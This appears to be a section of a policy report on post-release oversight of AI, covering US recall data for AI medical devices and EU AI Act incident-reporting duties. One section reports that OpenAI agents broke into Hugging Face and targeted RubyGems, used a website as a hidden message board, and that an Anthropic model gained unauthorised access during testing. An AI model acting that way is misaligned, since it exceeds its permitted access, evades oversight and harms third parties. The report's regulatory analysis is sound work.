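The best data on AI products after release come from medical devices in the United States. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 FDA-cleared AI devices. By November 2024 manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall in the US can mean correcting a device in place or taking it back.

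Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls. Manufacturers began 79 of the 182 recalls (43 percent) within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same legal route.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or on existing patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This estimate adjusts for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Listed companies may also sell more units, which gives more users a chance to notice a fault.

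A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 (4.8 percent) had a recall.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

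The raw difference is threefold, but device type may explain part of it. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of products that combine software with hardware and only 2.1 percent of standalone software. After adjusting for device type and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information were recalled at a 39 percent higher rate than devices with a study, with a plausible range from 16 percent lower to three and a half times as high. Missing clinical evidence is therefore a sensible reason to open a file early, though it only weakly suggests that the product will fail.

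The study can also help authorities decide when to compare a file with what happened after release. Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation, and a quarter took more than 1,092 days. An authority that checked only once, a year after authorisation, would miss most of them.

Many problems involved how people used the devices. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of such problems. A generalist can check whether the risk assessment covered such use.

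These percentages don't apply to Europe. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product but doesn't have to run a new trial of clinical effectiveness. EU law requires manufacturers to show that the device itself meets the safety and performance requirements, and a notified body checks most diagnostic software. These rules may prevent some failures, but nobody appears to have measured the recall rate of AI devices certified in the EU.

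The study by Ren and colleagues also has the nearest thing to European data. They searched regulators' websites in 18 European countries for field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a correction, and found 179 notices about 39 of the 903 devices. Because they started from a list of devices authorised in the US, their count leaves out devices sold only in Europe. They also don't report how many of the 903 were on sale in Europe. To calculate a European rate, someone would first need a list of the AI devices that notified bodies have certified.

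Recalls also undercount failures everywhere. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. A doctor who trusts a wrong result may never learn it was wrong. But a company that looks hard for faults may recall more devices than a careless competitor.

### Duties to monitor and report

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so an official can check whether the provider gathered the data it promised.

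The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for these plans, but in 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. The Commission must publish these by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Providers can fit the plan to their product, but officials will find the plans harder to compare.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, an incident qualifies if a malfunction leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

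The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's country.

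| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents with medical devices, under device law | Applies |
| Reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| Monitoring and incident reporting for Annex III systems | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products | In practice from 2 August 2028 |

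The last two rows include the words "in practice" because the legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but apparently not the articles on monitoring and reporting. Those articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, so they probably don't apply to anyone yet. Systems exempt because they were on the market earlier also appear to be free of these duties until their design changes. Providers may therefore not have to report at all on the products that have been in use the longest.

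For the largest models, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Regulators have little experience to draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that in July 2025 only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI.

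### What the AI Office learned from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. In the same summer as the breach, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

OpenAI did not formally report two other events. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about this and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

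OpenAI may have had no duty to report either event. It said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The law is also unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. In either case, the AI Office depended on OpenAI's judgement, and the public learned of the RubyGems case about four months late, from a source other than OpenAI.

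An authority can reduce this dependence by asking for the developer's internal log of incidents, including those it decided not to report and why. An official can then look for similar events that the developer classified differently.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's first formal requests to model providers, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen later described three safety topics: outside evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

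According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself says only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

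Following the worked example, officials can compare those replies with any model report the company sent under the code of practice. They can check whether the company foresaw an escape during testing, how likely it thought one was and which barriers it relied on. If both companies had called an escape very unlikely, two escapes in one summer would be strong evidence against those estimates. The Commission has not published such a comparison.

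### Whether the exemption for research covers the tests

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act didn't apply, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. The exemption makes sense because a company that had to satisfy a regulator before every experiment would struggle to study dangerous behaviour.

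Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, Stanciuc reports. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires providers of the largest models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

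Article 2 also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. This exclusion is of limited help to the Commission because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, and these escapes were unplanned.

Whether the exemption for testing before sale applies may depend on whether the model was already on the market. A provider that tests a model it already sells can hardly claim that the test came before the sale. The exemption is a much stronger defence for an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The AI Office can establish the facts without an engineer by asking which models were used in each test and when each model went on sale in the EU.

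### When nobody reports anything

A product may have no reported incidents because it is safe, or because its users don't notice or report its failures. Suppose hospitals use the stroke software on 10,000 patients with strokes and report no missed strokes. If hospitals report every miss, the true miss rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If they report only one miss in ten, the rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

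A lack of reports about a device may be weak evidence that it is safe. Of the 43 devices recalled in the United States that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching problem report in the US database and no matching safety notice in Europe. The researchers matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, an authority that waited for such reports would probably have had no warning about many of these products.

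Developers also decide how hard to look for incidents. A developer that invites complaints and investigates each one will report more incidents than one that makes complaining difficult, so an authority that ranks developers by their number of reports may punish the careful ones. When a developer reports very few incidents, the authority should ask how users can complain, how many did, and who decided that their complaints were not serious. It can then phone a few customers and compare their answers with the developer's.

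By the time an authority receives an incident report, someone has usually suffered the harm the risk assessment was supposed to prevent. Near misses can give an earlier warning. If a doctor notices a stroke that the software missed and treats the patient in time, the law may not require a report, but the software has failed in the same way as when nobody notices. An authority can ask the developer to record such cases and compare them with the file too.
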